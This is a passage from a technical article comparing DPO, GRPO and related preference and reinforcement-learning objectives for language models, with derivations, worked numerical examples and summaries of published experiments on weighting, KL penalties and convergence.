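| 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

DPO with one pair per prompt gives a hard problem as much weight as one that the model solves half the time, while GRPO gives the hard problem somewhat less. Summing DPO's loss over all correct–wrong pairs reproduces the weights of Dr. GRPO, which omits the original GRPO's division by the standard deviation.

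### Group scores as an average over pairs

Right-or-wrong rewards aren't needed to write a group update in terms of pairs. Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization*, prove a version for any rewards. They use the leave-one-out mean as the baseline, which changes the update only by the constant factor G/(G − 1). An answer's reward minus the mean of the others is the average of its differences from each of them:

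rᵢ − mean of the other rewards = (1/(G − 1)) × Σⱼ (rᵢ − rⱼ), over the answers j other than i

Multiplying by the gradient of answer i and averaging over the group gives a sum in which every pair appears twice. One term is (rᵢ − rⱼ) × ∇ log π(yᵢ | x), and the other is (rⱼ − rᵢ) × ∇ log π(yⱼ | x). Adding the two together gives

update = average over all pairs of ½ × (rᵢ − rⱼ) × (∇ log π(yᵢ | x) − ∇ log π(yⱼ | x))

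Statisticians call this kind of average over all pairs in a sample a second-order U-statistic. Each pair pushes its two answers apart with a strength proportional to the difference between their scores, so tied pairs contribute nothing. Dividing by the standard deviation would rescale all the pairs in a group by the same factor, so the identity would still hold.

The lemma allows an exact comparison with DPO. At the start of training every margin is zero, so DPO on all pairs pushes each pair apart with the same strength, β/2. In the group update, the strength is (rᵢ − rⱼ)/2. The two are proportional when every untied pair has the same score difference, which is always true with right-or-wrong rewards.

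Comparisons within a group can also replace a value model. Averaging one answer's pairs over every opponent the policy might produce gives half the answer's gradient times the difference between its reward and the policy's expected reward, plus a constant. A perfect value model would supply that same expected reward. Zhou and colleagues show that the extra error from using a finite group shrinks as 1/G², while the error that remains even with a perfect value model shrinks only as 1/G. Their main analysis covers GRPO without the probability ratios, the KL penalty or the division by the standard deviation, and a supplement extends it to all three.

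Wu and colleagues analyze the smallest possible group, which has two answers. If one is correct and the other wrong, their advantages are +1 and −1. Otherwise both are zero. If the model answers correctly with probability p, a correct answer is paired with a wrong one with probability 1 − p, so its advantage averages 1 − p. A wrong answer's advantage averages −p. Both averages equal the reward (1 or 0) minus p. Two-answer groups therefore give the same average update as large groups whose advantages are not divided by the standard deviation. Dividing by it multiplies the large-group update by 1/√(p(1 − p)). The paper's experiments compare groups of two with groups of sixteen, so they test the effect of group size, not the equivalence with DPO.

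### Four answers with graded scores

With graded scores, the objectives produce different updates from the first step. Suppose the policy still equals the reference policy, and four answers score 1.0, 0.9, 0.1 and 0. Two are good and two are poor, with little difference within each half.

Suppose four answers to a prompt score 1, 0.9, 0.1 and 0. GRPO subtracts the mean of 0.5, leaving +0.5, +0.4, −0.4 and −0.5, and then divides all four by the same standard deviation. DPO on all six pairs uses only which answer wins each comparison. The best answer wins three, the second wins two and loses one, the third wins one and loses two, and the worst loses three. Wins minus losses are therefore +3, +1, −1 and −3.

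Plackett–Luce treats a ranking of four answers as three successive choices. The first choice gives the top answer +3/4 and the other three −1/4 each. The second gives the runner-up +2/3 and the two below it −1/3 each, and the last gives +1/2 to the third answer and −1/2 to the fourth. The totals, from best to worst, are +0.75, +0.42, −0.08 and −1.08. Training on only the best and worst answers leaves out the two in the middle. Each row in the table is divided by the coefficient of its top answer.

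| Objective | Score 1.0 | Score 0.9 | Score 0.1 | Score 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 1 | 0.80 | −0.80 | −1 |
| DPO, all pairs | 1 | 0.33 | −0.33 | −1 |
| Plackett–Luce | 1 | 0.56 | −0.11 | −1.44 |
| DPO, best against worst | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

All four objectives raise the top answer and lower the bottom one, but they treat the middle answers differently. GRPO raises the second answer nearly as much as the first. DPO on all pairs raises it only a third as much as the first, because it counts the second answer's loss to the first by 0.1 the same as the third answer's loss to the second by 0.8. Plackett–Luce leaves the third answer almost unchanged despite its poor score, and gives the worst answer the largest coefficient because that answer appears in all three choices and loses every time.

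The angle between two updates measures how much their directions differ. In the simplest model, these four answers are the only ones, and each has a probability of one quarter and its own logit. The change in the logits is then proportional to the coefficients. GRPO's update points along the gradient of the average score. The update from DPO on all pairs is 20 degrees away from that gradient, the Plackett–Luce update is 27 degrees away and the single-pair update is 39 degrees away. These angles are well below 90 degrees, so a small enough step with any of the four objectives raises the average score. In a real network, the answers share parameters, so the angles could be larger or smaller.

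If the scores were 1, 1, 0 and 0 instead, the objectives would agree. GRPO and DPO on all correct–wrong pairs would both give 1, 1, −1 and −1. Plackett–Luce and the single pair would give the same values on average if training broke ties at random.

### A group update as a step towards a target list

A second theorem connects group scores with listwise losses. In *Listwise Policy Optimization*, Qu, Wang and colleagues (2026) look only at the relative shares of the G sampled answers. For each answer i, let sᵢ be the log of the ratio between its probability under the current policy and its probability under the policy that generated it. The softmax of these log-ratios gives each answer a share Pᵢ. Immediately after sampling, every log-ratio is zero, so every share is 1/G.

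The target is the softmax of the advantages. In the four-answer example, GRPO's advantages are +1.10, +0.88, −0.88 and −1.10, and the target shares are 0.49, 0.39, 0.07 and 0.05. Training could move the shares towards the target by reducing KL(P ‖ target), which researchers call the reverse KL divergence. A gradient step on it gives answer i the coefficient

cᵢ = Pᵢ × (eᵢ − ē), where eᵢ = Aᵢ − sᵢ and ē is the average of e weighted by the shares

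Right after sampling, each s is zero and each P is 1/G. The advantages sum to zero, so ē is also zero and the coefficient is Aᵢ/G, the same as GRPO's.

Qu and colleagues use the result to compare ways of normalising rewards. Adding a constant to every reward leaves a softmax unchanged, so subtracting the mean has no effect on the target. Dividing every reward by the same number makes the target sharper or flatter. Without dividing by the standard deviation, the target shares in the example are 0.37, 0.34, 0.15 and 0.14, which keep the order but separate good responses from poor ones much less.

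The theorem assumes only that the advantages sum to zero, so it also applies to the coefficients of DPO and Plackett–Luce. If DPO's coefficients on all pairs are scaled so that the largest matches GRPO's top advantage, the first update is a step towards shares of 0.55, 0.26, 0.13 and 0.06. Every objective in the table above can therefore be read as a move towards some target list. The objectives differ in their target lists, so the theorem is more useful for comparing them than for showing that they agree.

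Exact agreement also depends on the direction of the KL divergence. The forward version, KL(target ‖ P), gives each answer a coefficient equal to its target share minus its current share. In the example, the coefficients divided by the top answer's are 1, 0.59, −0.77 and −0.82, so the forward version differs from GRPO even at the first step. It is essentially the ListNet loss, with the sampling policy as the reference and targets computed from the rewards. Qu and colleagues train models with both versions, and both usually beat the ordinary group methods in their tests.

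With two answers, one right and one wrong, the forward version comes close to DPO. Let Δ be the correct answer's log-ratio minus the wrong one's. With GRPO's normalisation the target shares are 0.88 and 0.12, and the loss is

loss = −0.88 × log σ(Δ) − 0.12 × log σ(−Δ)

DPO with β = 1 has only the first term, with a weight of 1. The second term stops the gap from growing without limit, and the loss is lowest at Δ = 2. A sharper target brings the loss closer to DPO's. Qu and colleagues list other differences. DPO trains on a fixed dataset, measures log-ratios from a fixed reference policy and assumes a Bradley–Terry model of preferences. Their method draws new samples, measures log-ratios from the latest policy and needs no model of preferences.

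### DPO and GRPO from a probability model of the batch

De Vries, Lawrence and Dai (2026), in *Follow the Winners*, reach both methods from a more general starting point. They use control as inference, an approach that treats learning to act well as a problem of probability: given that the outcome was good, which actions were likely? Their version conditions on a comparison within a batch of N answers. A function Φ, the potential, gives the probability of the observed comparison, and training maximises a lower bound on the log-probability of that comparison:

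bound = E[log Φ(batch)] − N × KL(q ‖ π)

Here q is the improved policy that training is looking for, and π is the policy it starts from. If Φ is the Plackett–Luce probability of a ranking, with each answer's implicit reward as its strength, then for two answers

Φ = e^s_w / (e^s_w + e^s_l) = σ(s_w − s_l)

The negative logarithm of this quantity is the DPO loss, with π serving as the reference policy. Rafailov and colleagues had already generalised DPO to Plackett–Luce rankings. The new derivation goes in the opposite direction and yields both the pairwise loss and the KL penalty from a single bound.

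GRPO requires a different potential, which gives only the probability that a particular answer wins. An answer's strength is now e^r, with r its actual reward, and its coefficient is

cᵢ = rᵢ − log Σⱼ e^rⱼ

This gives −0.99, −1.09, −1.89 and −1.99 for the four answers. Replacing the logarithm with the mean reward gives GRPO's coefficients before division by the standard deviation, which are +0.5, +0.4, −0.4 and −0.5. Because the mean reward is always smaller than the logarithm, subtracting it gives larger values, so GRPO's coefficients are upper bounds on the exact ones. De Vries and colleagues acknowledge that maximising an upper bound doesn't guarantee progress on the quantity it bounds.

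This makes DPO and GRPO related, but the strengths in their potentials have different sources. DPO computes them from the policy's own probabilities and takes the winner from the data, while GRPO uses the rewards themselves as the strengths, so the size of the rewards matters.

Learning from wins and learning from scores can favour different answers when the same answer can get different scores on different occasions, for example because a judge is inconsistent. Suppose scores in a pool of answers follow a normal distribution with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. Answer X always scores 0.3, and answer Y scores 0 on average with a standard deviation of 1.73. Y is worse on average, but it beats a random answer from the pool 31 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent for X. A method that learns from wins therefore favours Y, while GRPO's mean-centred rewards favour X on average.

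De Vries and colleagues saw this conflict in a simulation where a learner chose repeatedly among several options. One option's payoffs were very noisy and averaged zero, while the best option's averaged 10. As the noise grew, the learner trained with DPO stopped favoring the best option. The learner trained with GRPO still favored it, but only with a learning rate that fell as the noise rose. The conflict can't arise with right-or-wrong rewards, because an answer that succeeds more often also wins more often.

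### What "secretly DPO" leaves out

The claim in *It Takes Two* depends on a broad definition of "contrastive". Wu and colleagues call a loss contrastive if its gradient is a term for preferred answers minus a term for rejected ones, whatever coefficient each token gets. GRPO and DPO both fit this definition, but so does ASFT, a pointwise loss. Gorbatovski and colleagues compared pairwise and pointwise losses and showed that two losses can both be contrastive in this sense and still train noticeably different models.

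The most important omission is that DPO gives a pair less weight as the policy gets better at separating it. Truong and colleagues write that DPO and GRPO share the same "optimization direction", but their proof shows only that both updates are sums of the same pair differences with positive weights. Two such sums can point in opposite directions if their weights differ. Suppose one pair pushes a parameter by −3 and another pushes it by +1. With equal weights, as in GRPO, the total is −2. If the policy already separates the first pair well but has the second in the wrong order, DPO might weight them 0.1 and 0.9, and the total becomes +0.6.

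GRPO's signal also fades, but by prompt rather than by pair. When the model solves a problem 90 per cent of the time, only 18 per cent of two-answer groups contain one correct and one wrong answer, and at 99 per cent only 2 per cent do. These mixed groups still get full-sized advantages.

Truong and colleagues' own results show that two objectives can push each pair in the same direction without producing similar performance. A model trained with plain DPO on whole sequences of tool use solved 30 per cent of the AIME 2024 problems, while one trained with Flow-GRPO, a version of GRPO for such sequences, solved 40 per cent. On GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants, the scores were 21.3 and 33.1 per cent. Their training also samples four sequences per question from the current policy and pairs the best with the worst, although they present DPO as a way to avoid repeated sampling from that policy.

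The methods also treat length differently. The update in *It Takes Two* divides each answer's gradient by its number of tokens, as the original GRPO does, so it pushes each token less in a long answer than in a short one. DPO uses the log-probability of the whole answer, so it pushes every token in both answers equally hard. The two updates therefore differ even for a single pair with right-or-wrong rewards. Truong and colleagues work with whole answers, so their result applies to versions of GRPO that don't divide by length.

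GRPO and DPO also use the reference policy differently. Wu and colleagues leave out GRPO's KL penalty because they regard it as a regulariser that doesn't alter the core behaviour. Leaving it out makes no difference at the first update if the policy equals the reference, since the penalty's gradient is then zero. Later, the penalty pulls every token back towards its reference probability, whether the answer was good or bad. A token at twice its reference probability gets an extra coefficient of −0.5β, and one at half gets +β. This pull continues even when all the answers in a group have the same reward. In DPO, the reference affects only the size of the weight on a pair, not the direction of the push, so DPO always pushes the two answers further apart, though more and more weakly.

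Clipping can upset the balance between correct and wrong answers. Wu and colleagues call it a minor modification, and it has no effect on the first update from a batch. On later updates, it removes the contributions of individual tokens that have reached a limit. If half the tokens in the correct answers have reached the upper limit and none in the wrong answers have reached the lower one, the update loses about half its upward push and none of its downward push, so it is no longer a multiple of g⁺ − g⁻.

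These differences all grow as the policy changes. Qu and colleagues prove that the gap between an unclipped group update and the reverse-KL step grows in proportion to the largest relative change in any answer's probability since sampling. The table shows how quickly the objectives can diverge by giving their coefficients for one correct and one wrong answer. It assumes that training has raised the correct answer's log-probability and lowered the wrong one's by the same amount, that DPO uses β = 1 with the sampling policy as its reference, and that GRPO's ratio is computed on the whole answer.

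| Gap between the two log-ratios | GRPO, no clipping | GRPO, clipped at 20 per cent | Reverse-KL step | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.50, −0.50 | +0.50, −0.50 | +0.50, −0.50 | +0.50, −0.50 |
| 1 | +0.82, −0.30 | 0, 0 | +0.20, −0.20 | +0.27, −0.27 |
| 2 | +1.36, −0.18 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | +0.12, −0.12 |

The methods are identical in the first row. By the last row, unclipped GRPO pushes the correct answer almost three times as hard as it did at the start, and DPO is still widening the gap, though slowly. The reverse-KL step has reached its target and stopped, and clipped GRPO stopped even earlier.

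How much this matters depends on how often training returns to the first row. GRPO returns to it with each new batch, because the latest policy generates the answers and every ratio starts again at 1. DPO would do the same if it drew new pairs at every step and used the current policy as its reference. Each DPO update would then be a fixed multiple of a two-answer GRPO update on the same pair, apart from the treatment of length. The original form of DPO keeps the same pairs and reference throughout, so it leaves the first row after its first few updates and doesn't return.

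## Whether the objectives lead to the same final model

Training converges when the updates to the model's probabilities cancel out. If the objective penalises drift from the reference policy, this happens where the gradients of the penalty and the reward balance. Two objectives can therefore produce the same first update but converge to different policies. Most of the theory assumes that the model can represent any distribution over answers and that training continues until it converges. Real training runs only approximate these conditions.

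### The optimum that DPO and reward maximisation share

The optimal policy under classical reward maximisation with a KL penalty is the reference policy times e^(r/β), rescaled to sum to 1. Suppose a question has one correct answer with reward 1 and one wrong answer with reward 0, and the reference policy gives the correct answer with probability 0.2. At β = 1, the optimal policy multiplies the correct answer's odds of 1 to 4 by e, which raises its probability to 0.40.

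DPO has the same optimum if preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model with these rewards, which means that judges prefer the correct answer 73 per cent of the time. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) prove in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that DPO ends at the same policy as fitting a reward model to the same pairs and then maximising its reward, as long as the best-fitting rewards are finite. This holds even if no Bradley–Terry rewards fit the preferences exactly. Both methods minimise the same loss on the pairs, so any errors this loss causes affect both.

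At this optimum the wrong answer is still the likelier one, at 0.60. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue from such cases that the two methods are equivalent only if the optimal policy favours the preferred answer in every pair, which requires

log(π_ref(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)) > −(r(y_w) − r(y_l))/β

In the example, the left side is −1.39 and the right side is −1, so the condition fails. But DPO's loss, averaged over judges who pick the wrong answer 27 per cent of the time, is still lowest at 0.40. The condition therefore determines whether the shared optimum ranks the answers correctly, not whether the methods share it. Yang and colleagues propose moving the optimum away from the classical one by adding a constraint that favours the preferred answer outright.

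### Where GRPO settles

Vojnovic and Yun study GRPO's stationary policies, which are the policies that GRPO leaves unchanged when it trains them on their own answers. They find that these policies differ from the classical optimum in two ways, one due to the penalty and one due to the advantages.

GRPO's penalty term, π_ref/π − log(π_ref/π) − 1, is a correct estimate of KL(π ‖ π_ref) when the answers come from the current policy. Its gradient is a different matter. The penalty adds β × (π_ref/π − 1) to each sampled answer's coefficient, and averaging over the policy's answers gives

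β × Σ_y π(y | x) × (π_ref(y | x)/π(y | x) − 1) × ∇ log π(y | x) = β × Σ_y π_ref(y | x) × ∇ log π(y | x)

The −1 drops out because ∇ log π averages to zero. The remaining step reduces KL(π_ref ‖ π), with the two distributions swapped. This divergence is large when the policy almost never gives an answer that the reference policy often gives, so reducing it keeps those answers from disappearing.

Let A(y) be an answer's average advantage in groups drawn from the policy itself. The stationary policy then satisfies

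π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) / (1 − A(y)/β)

The classical optimum has an exponential in place of this fraction, so the two give poor answers very different probabilities. At β = 0.04, the value used in *DeepSeekMath*, the fraction reduces an answer with an average advantage of −1 to 1/26 of its reference probability. The exponential would divide that reference probability by about 70 billion before rescaling.

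The advantages depend on the group size. In a group of two, dividing by the standard deviation gives the higher score +1 and the lower score −1, however large the difference between them. A(y) is then the chance that y beats another answer from the policy minus the chance that it loses. In a very large group, A(y) is the reward minus the policy's mean reward, divided by the standard deviation. Vojnovic and Yun point out that this division is equivalent to multiplying β by the standard deviation, so the penalty gets weaker as the policy concentrates on answers with the same score.

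### One question, several endpoints

For the two-answer question, let p be the correct answer's final probability and p_ref its reference probability. Groups of two give

p = ½ × (1 − β + √((1 − β)² + 4β × p_ref))

and very large groups settle where

β × (p − p_ref) = √(p(1 − p))

With p_ref = 0.2 and β = 1, training ends at a probability of √0.2 ≈ 0.45 for groups of two and about 0.67 for very large groups. Both values come from the stationarity condition, which also gives the figures for groups of eight.

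| Objective | Final probability at β = 1 | Final probability at β = 0.04 |
|---|---|---|
| Classical reward maximisation | 0.40 | above 0.9999 |
| GRPO, groups of 2 | 0.45 | 0.97 |
| GRPO, groups of 8 | 0.64 | 0.99 |
| GRPO, very large groups | 0.67 | 0.999 |

At β = 1, most of the gap comes from dividing by the standard deviation. If GRPO used the ordinary KL divergence, groups of two would end at the classical 0.40 and very large groups at 0.68, so swapping the distributions in the divergence changes little. At β = 0.04, the order reverses. Every method strongly favours the correct answer, but GRPO's penalty keeps the wrong answer's probability above zero, at about 3 per cent with groups of two.

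These endpoints only approximate the results of real runs. Vojnovic and Yun leave out clipping and treat each answer as a single choice, while DeepSeek applies the penalty token by token. DeepSeek also replaced R1-Zero's reference policy every 400 steps, which moves the endpoint each time. If training with groups of two at β = 1 converged before each replacement, the correct answer's probability would rise from 0.20 to 0.45, then 0.67, then 0.82, and eventually approach 1.

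### How far GRPO raises the success rate

Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, follows the success rate from round to round instead of solving for the endpoint. The analysis uses right-or-wrong rewards, very large groups and the ordinary KL divergence. In each round, the current policy's success rate p sets the advantages, and training then runs to the optimum for those advantages:

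new odds of success = reference odds × e^(1/(β√(p(1 − p))))

When β = 1, the success rate starts at 0.2, jumps to 0.75, then falls to 0.72 and 0.70 as it approaches 0.68. The multiplier is always greater than 1, so wherever the process settles, the success rate must be higher than the reference policy's. Mroueh calls this success amplification. Classical reward maximisation also raises the success rate at every β, so the guarantee is not specific to this process.

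The process can settle at several different success rates. In the example, a policy whose success rate got above about 0.94 would continue to practically 1 instead of returning to 0.68. Small changes in β can also have large effects. At β = 0.85, the success rate climbs from 0.2 to practically 1, while with GRPO's actual penalty it would stop at 0.73. The direction of the KL divergence therefore matters a great deal at β = 0.85, though it hardly mattered at β = 1.

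To test the theory, Mroueh trained the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Instruct on GSM8K with groups of 16 and β = 0.1. The average success rate on the 1,319 test questions rose from 21 to 37.5 per cent. The success rate quickly reached 100 per cent on some questions, oscillated on others, and barely changed on questions the model had never solved. The theory predicts all three patterns.

The theory overestimates the gain. At β = 0.1, the multiplier is at least e²⁰, or about 485 million, so a question the model had solved once in a thousand attempts should end with a success rate above 99.99 per cent. Mroueh attributes the gap to statistical and computational errors. The test questions were also new to the model, and the formula covers only questions the model trains on. The KL penalty probably had little effect on where this run stopped.

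### When preferences are nearly certain

DPO agrees with reward maximisation only if judges sometimes choose the worse answer. If they prefer the correct answer every time, the Bradley–Terry model can fit their choices only with an infinite reward difference. The optimum then gives the correct answer with probability 1, however large the penalty weight β is. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues proposed IPO for this reason. It replaces the log-odds of winning, which have no upper limit, with the probability of winning, which can't exceed 1.

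The table shows the results of applying the three pairwise rules to the question above, again with p_ref = 0.2 and β = 1. The GRPO column is based on noisy scores that put the correct answer ahead equally often.

| How often the correct answer wins | DPO | GRPO, groups of 2 | IPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 73% | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| 95% | 0.83 | 0.42 | 0.28 |
| 99% | 0.96 | 0.44 | 0.29 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 0.45 | 0.29 |

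The figures for GRPO and IPO change little between 95 and 100 per cent, while DPO's rise from 0.83 to 1. IPO's figures are lower than GRPO's partly because GRPO uses wins minus losses, which doubles the gap between the two answers. IPO at β = 0.5 therefore shifts the model about as strongly as GRPO at β = 1.

Preferences in training data often look unanimous even when other judges would disagree. If 80 per cent of judges prefer an answer, three independent judges will all prefer it about half the time, and a single comparison always looks unanimous. Pairs built from a correctness check always favour the correct answer, so converting rewards of 1 and 0 into pairs changes the target from 0.40 under reward maximisation to 1 under DPO.

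Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues demonstrated the problem with three answers, a uniform reference policy and one comparison for each pair, all consistent with a single ranking. After 18,000 training steps, DPO had moved to the top answer at every β they tried, while IPO stayed near the reference policy when β was large. They suggest that standard RLHF avoids this extreme because developers regularise the reward model, which keeps its rewards finite. Language models trained with DPO are also usually far from the optimum when training stops, so the number of steps limits how far they drift from the reference policy, an effect the theory leaves out. β still matters because it controls how fast each pair's weight fades.

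### When the optimum depends on the pairs

When raters have different tastes, their combined preferences may not fit any set of Bradley–Terry rewards. Suppose half the raters follow the Bradley–Terry model with rewards of 4, 2 and 0 for answers A, B and C, and the other half choose at random. A then beats B 69 per cent of the time, B beats C equally often, and A beats C 74 per cent of the time. Given the first two rates, A would have to beat C 83 per cent of the time under the Bradley–Terry model. Training with DPO on only A–B and B–C pairs therefore puts A's implicit reward 1.60 above C's, while training on only A–C pairs puts it 1.05 above.

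Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, prove that DPO's optimum is the same for every way of sampling the answers only if preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly. Otherwise, DPO fits each answer's average win rate over the answers it was compared with, so the optimum depends on the sampling, and collecting more data of the same kind doesn't change that. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) expresses the fit as a weighted sum of KL divergences between true and fitted choice probabilities, with one weight per compared pair. A network too limited to match every pair will make its largest errors where those weights are small.

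When preferences are cyclic, how often each answer is sampled can change which one comes first. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 80 per cent of the time, and the reference policy is uniform. If 60 per cent of the sampled answers are A, 30 per cent B and 10 per cent C, IPO at β = 0.1 gives C a probability of 0.55, A 0.40 and B 0.05. C comes first because it usually beats A, the most frequently sampled answer. If the shares were 60 per cent B, 30 per cent C and 10 per cent A, A would come first. DPO ranks the answers in the same order as IPO here, since its implicit rewards rise with the same average win rates.

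This dependence compounds when the current model supplies the next round of pairs. Chen and colleagues analyse repeated rounds of IPO, each trained to its optimum. With the 80 per cent cycle, a fixed uniform reference policy and all pairs from the current model, the policy never converges if β is below about 0.17. With a consistent ranking in which preferences strengthen as answers get further apart, all the probability moves to the top answer if the reference policy is always updated to match the current model. They find similar behaviour for DPO. Refreshing both the pairs and the reference policy brings DPO's updates closer to GRPO's, but it therefore also removes the fixed reference that gave DPO a moderate optimum.

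To see how common these effects might be, the researchers built 118 cyclic and 4,924 consistent preference tables from human ratings of four answers to each prompt. On average, the oscillations in the cyclic tables and the concentration in the consistent ones both grew when the reference policy followed the current model more closely, when the KL penalty was weaker, or when more of the pairs came from the current model. The researchers iterated the formula without training a language model, and they judged each pair on a randomly chosen quality such as helpfulness, which makes cycles more likely.

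### What survives without a KL penalty

Reasoning training often drops the KL penalty. The direction of the divergence then has no effect, and on the two-answer question classical reward maximisation and GRPO with any group size both have their optimum at a probability of 1. IPO and DPO approach the same result as β falls to zero. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, note that this is a drawback for matters of taste, because a policy that maximises reward without a penalty gives the same answer every time even if only 51 per cent of people prefer it. Adding a KL penalty doesn't make the policy match the 51 per cent either, because the result also depends on the reference policy's probabilities. Xiao and colleagues propose an entropy bonus that does produce a match.

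Training with groups of two favours the answer that wins most often, while training with very large groups favours the one with the highest average score. These can be different answers when scores are noisy.

Dividing by the standard deviation also affects how a model trades off success on different prompts when it can't solve them all. With very large groups and right-or-wrong rewards, the division multiplies the gradient of each prompt's success rate p by 1/√(p(1 − p)). GRPO then maximises the sum of 2 arcsin(√p) over prompts, while GRPO without the division maximises the sum of p. Raising one success rate from 0.50 to 0.60 adds 0.10 to the sum of p, and raising another from 0.90 to 0.98 adds 0.08. On the arcsine scale the gains are 0.20 and 0.36, so the second change raises the objective more when GRPO includes the division.

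Finally, the source of the answers matters more without a penalty. All correct answers have the same reward, so without a penalty the objective doesn't determine how often the model should give each one. Under the classical penalty or GRPO's, two correct answers with reference probabilities of 0.15 and 0.05 keep their ratio of 3 to 1. Without a penalty, the more common answer appears in more groups, and the ratio tends to grow.

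Offline methods can also leave the probability of answers missing from the data unconstrained. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues give an example with three possible answers where the pairs contain only two of them. IPO's loss is then the same whatever probability the third answer has, so infinitely many policies minimise it. The same holds for DPO. Unlike training on a fixed set of pairs, GRPO can correct this, because a third answer that becomes common soon appears in a group and gets a score.

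## Whether the size of score differences should count

Suppose two answers to one prompt score 1.0 and 0.9, and two answers to another prompt score 1.0 and 0. An objective that uses raw score differences pushes the second pair apart ten times as hard as the first. GRPO divides each prompt's advantages by their standard deviation, so the answers in both pairs get advantages of +1 and −1. DPO uses only the order of the answers, so it also gives both pairs the same initial push. With more than two answers, GRPO's rescaling preserves the relative sizes of the gaps between scores, which an objective based only on order ignores.

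Right-or-wrong rewards have no finer gaps to preserve. For them, the choice only determines how much each prompt counts in the update.

### How much a hard prompt counts

For a group with a share p of correct answers, GRPO's update is √(p(1 − p)) × (g⁺ − g⁻), where g⁺ and g⁻ are again the mean gradients of correct and wrong answers. The factor √(p(1 − p)) is the standard deviation of the rewards. Dr. GRPO doesn't divide by that standard deviation, so its factor is p(1 − p), apart from its correction for answer length. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces MaxRL, which divides by the mean reward, p, instead, so its factor is 1 − p.

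| Success rate p | Dr. GRPO, p(1 − p) | GRPO, √(p(1 − p)) | MaxRL, 1 − p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.10 |

With large groups, a prompt that the model solves 10 per cent of the time counts 0.36 times as much under Dr. GRPO as one it solves half the time, 0.6 times as much under GRPO and 1.8 times as much under MaxRL. The weights themselves at this 10 per cent success rate are 0.09, 0.3 and 0.9. With groups of eight, they fall on average to about 0.08, 0.21 and 0.47, because chance variation matters more and 43 per cent of groups contain no correct answer.

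*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) calls the match between GRPO's factor and the standard deviation the group-standard-deviation identity. The identity is exact for any group size, but only when rewards are right-or-wrong and only for the first update from a batch.

Researchers disagree about the direction of GRPO's "difficulty bias". Liu and colleagues object that dividing by the standard deviation gives very easy and very hard prompts too much weight, while Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *DisCO*, object that GRPO gives those prompts too little. The two groups measure weight differently. Li and colleagues look at the factor in front of g⁺ − g⁻, which shrinks towards zero for very easy and very hard prompts. Liu and colleagues compare GRPO with the gradient of the success rate p, which is p(1 − p) × (g⁺ − g⁻). Relative to that gradient,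 GRPO's weight is 1/√(p(1 − p)), which is 2 at p = 0.5 and 3.3 at p = 0.1 or 0.9.

MaxRL's weight relative to the same gradient is 1/p, so it maximises the sum of log p over prompts. Raising a success rate from 1 to 2 per cent then counts as much as raising another from 50 to 100 per cent. The gradient of log p can also be written in terms of pass@k:

∇ log p = ∇pass@1 + ½ ∇pass@2 + ⅓ ∇pass@3 + …

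Ordinary reward maximisation keeps only the first term. MaxRL with G answers per prompt estimates the first G − 1 terms, so a larger group both reduces noise and brings the objective closer to log p.

### Tests of the scaling

With right-or-wrong rewards, removing GRPO's division by the standard deviation should make only a modest difference. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (2026) points out that when a group of up to 16 answers includes both right and wrong ones, the standard deviation of its rewards is at least 0.24. The maximum is 0.5, so the division changes the relative weight of two such groups by a factor of about two at most.

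Bay and Yearick estimate the effect on Big-Math, a set of 215,608 problems that Llama-3.1-8B had attempted 64 times each. With very large groups, problems with success rates below 10 or above 90 per cent would supply 24.7 per cent of the total weight under GRPO and 13.9 per cent under Dr. GRPO. In a simulation with groups of eight, the shares were 17.0 and 14.3 per cent.

*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) changed the parts of GRPO step by step on a 1-billion-parameter model, with 80 training steps on GSM8K. Standard GRPO reached 52.6 per cent. A variant that didn't divide by answer length or standard deviation reached 52.9 and 54.4 per cent in two runs. Its average lead over standard GRPO was smaller than the difference between those two runs. All the variants were still changing when training stopped, so longer training might have separated them.

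*Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) found that dividing by the standard deviation helped when many training prompts remained unsolved. The experiment trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the harder MATH problems and tested it on the AMC competition. Dividing by each prompt's standard deviation worked best, followed by a single standard deviation for all prompts, and then no division. When the training set included easy problems and the model already solved most of it, the three versions scored within one standard deviation of each other across three runs.

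Dividing by the standard deviation can hurt training when almost all rewards are equal. *Part I* (2025), a study of common training tricks, found that removing this division made training on easy data more stable, because a tiny standard deviation had inflated the advantages. The average in that test was taken over a whole batch instead of one prompt's group, so the result does not directly apply to GRPO's usual formula.

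Removing the division can also cause problems when training combines several rewards. *GDPO* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to call software tools, with rewards for a correct call and for the correct format. Over five runs, average accuracy differed little, at 30.2 per cent with the division and 29.3 per cent without it. But the share of outputs in the correct format was 76.3 per cent with the division and zero without it, compared with 4.7 per cent for the untrained model.

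MaxRL changes the weights more than removing the standard deviation does, and its reported effects are larger. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base on about 50,000 mathematics problems for 1,000 steps, with 16 answers per problem. MaxRL matched or beat GRPO on pass@1 on all four benchmarks. Its pass@k was higher than that of both GRPO and the untrained model in seven of the eight model-benchmark combinations. GRPO needed 2.3 to 19.2 times as many samples to reach the same pass@k.

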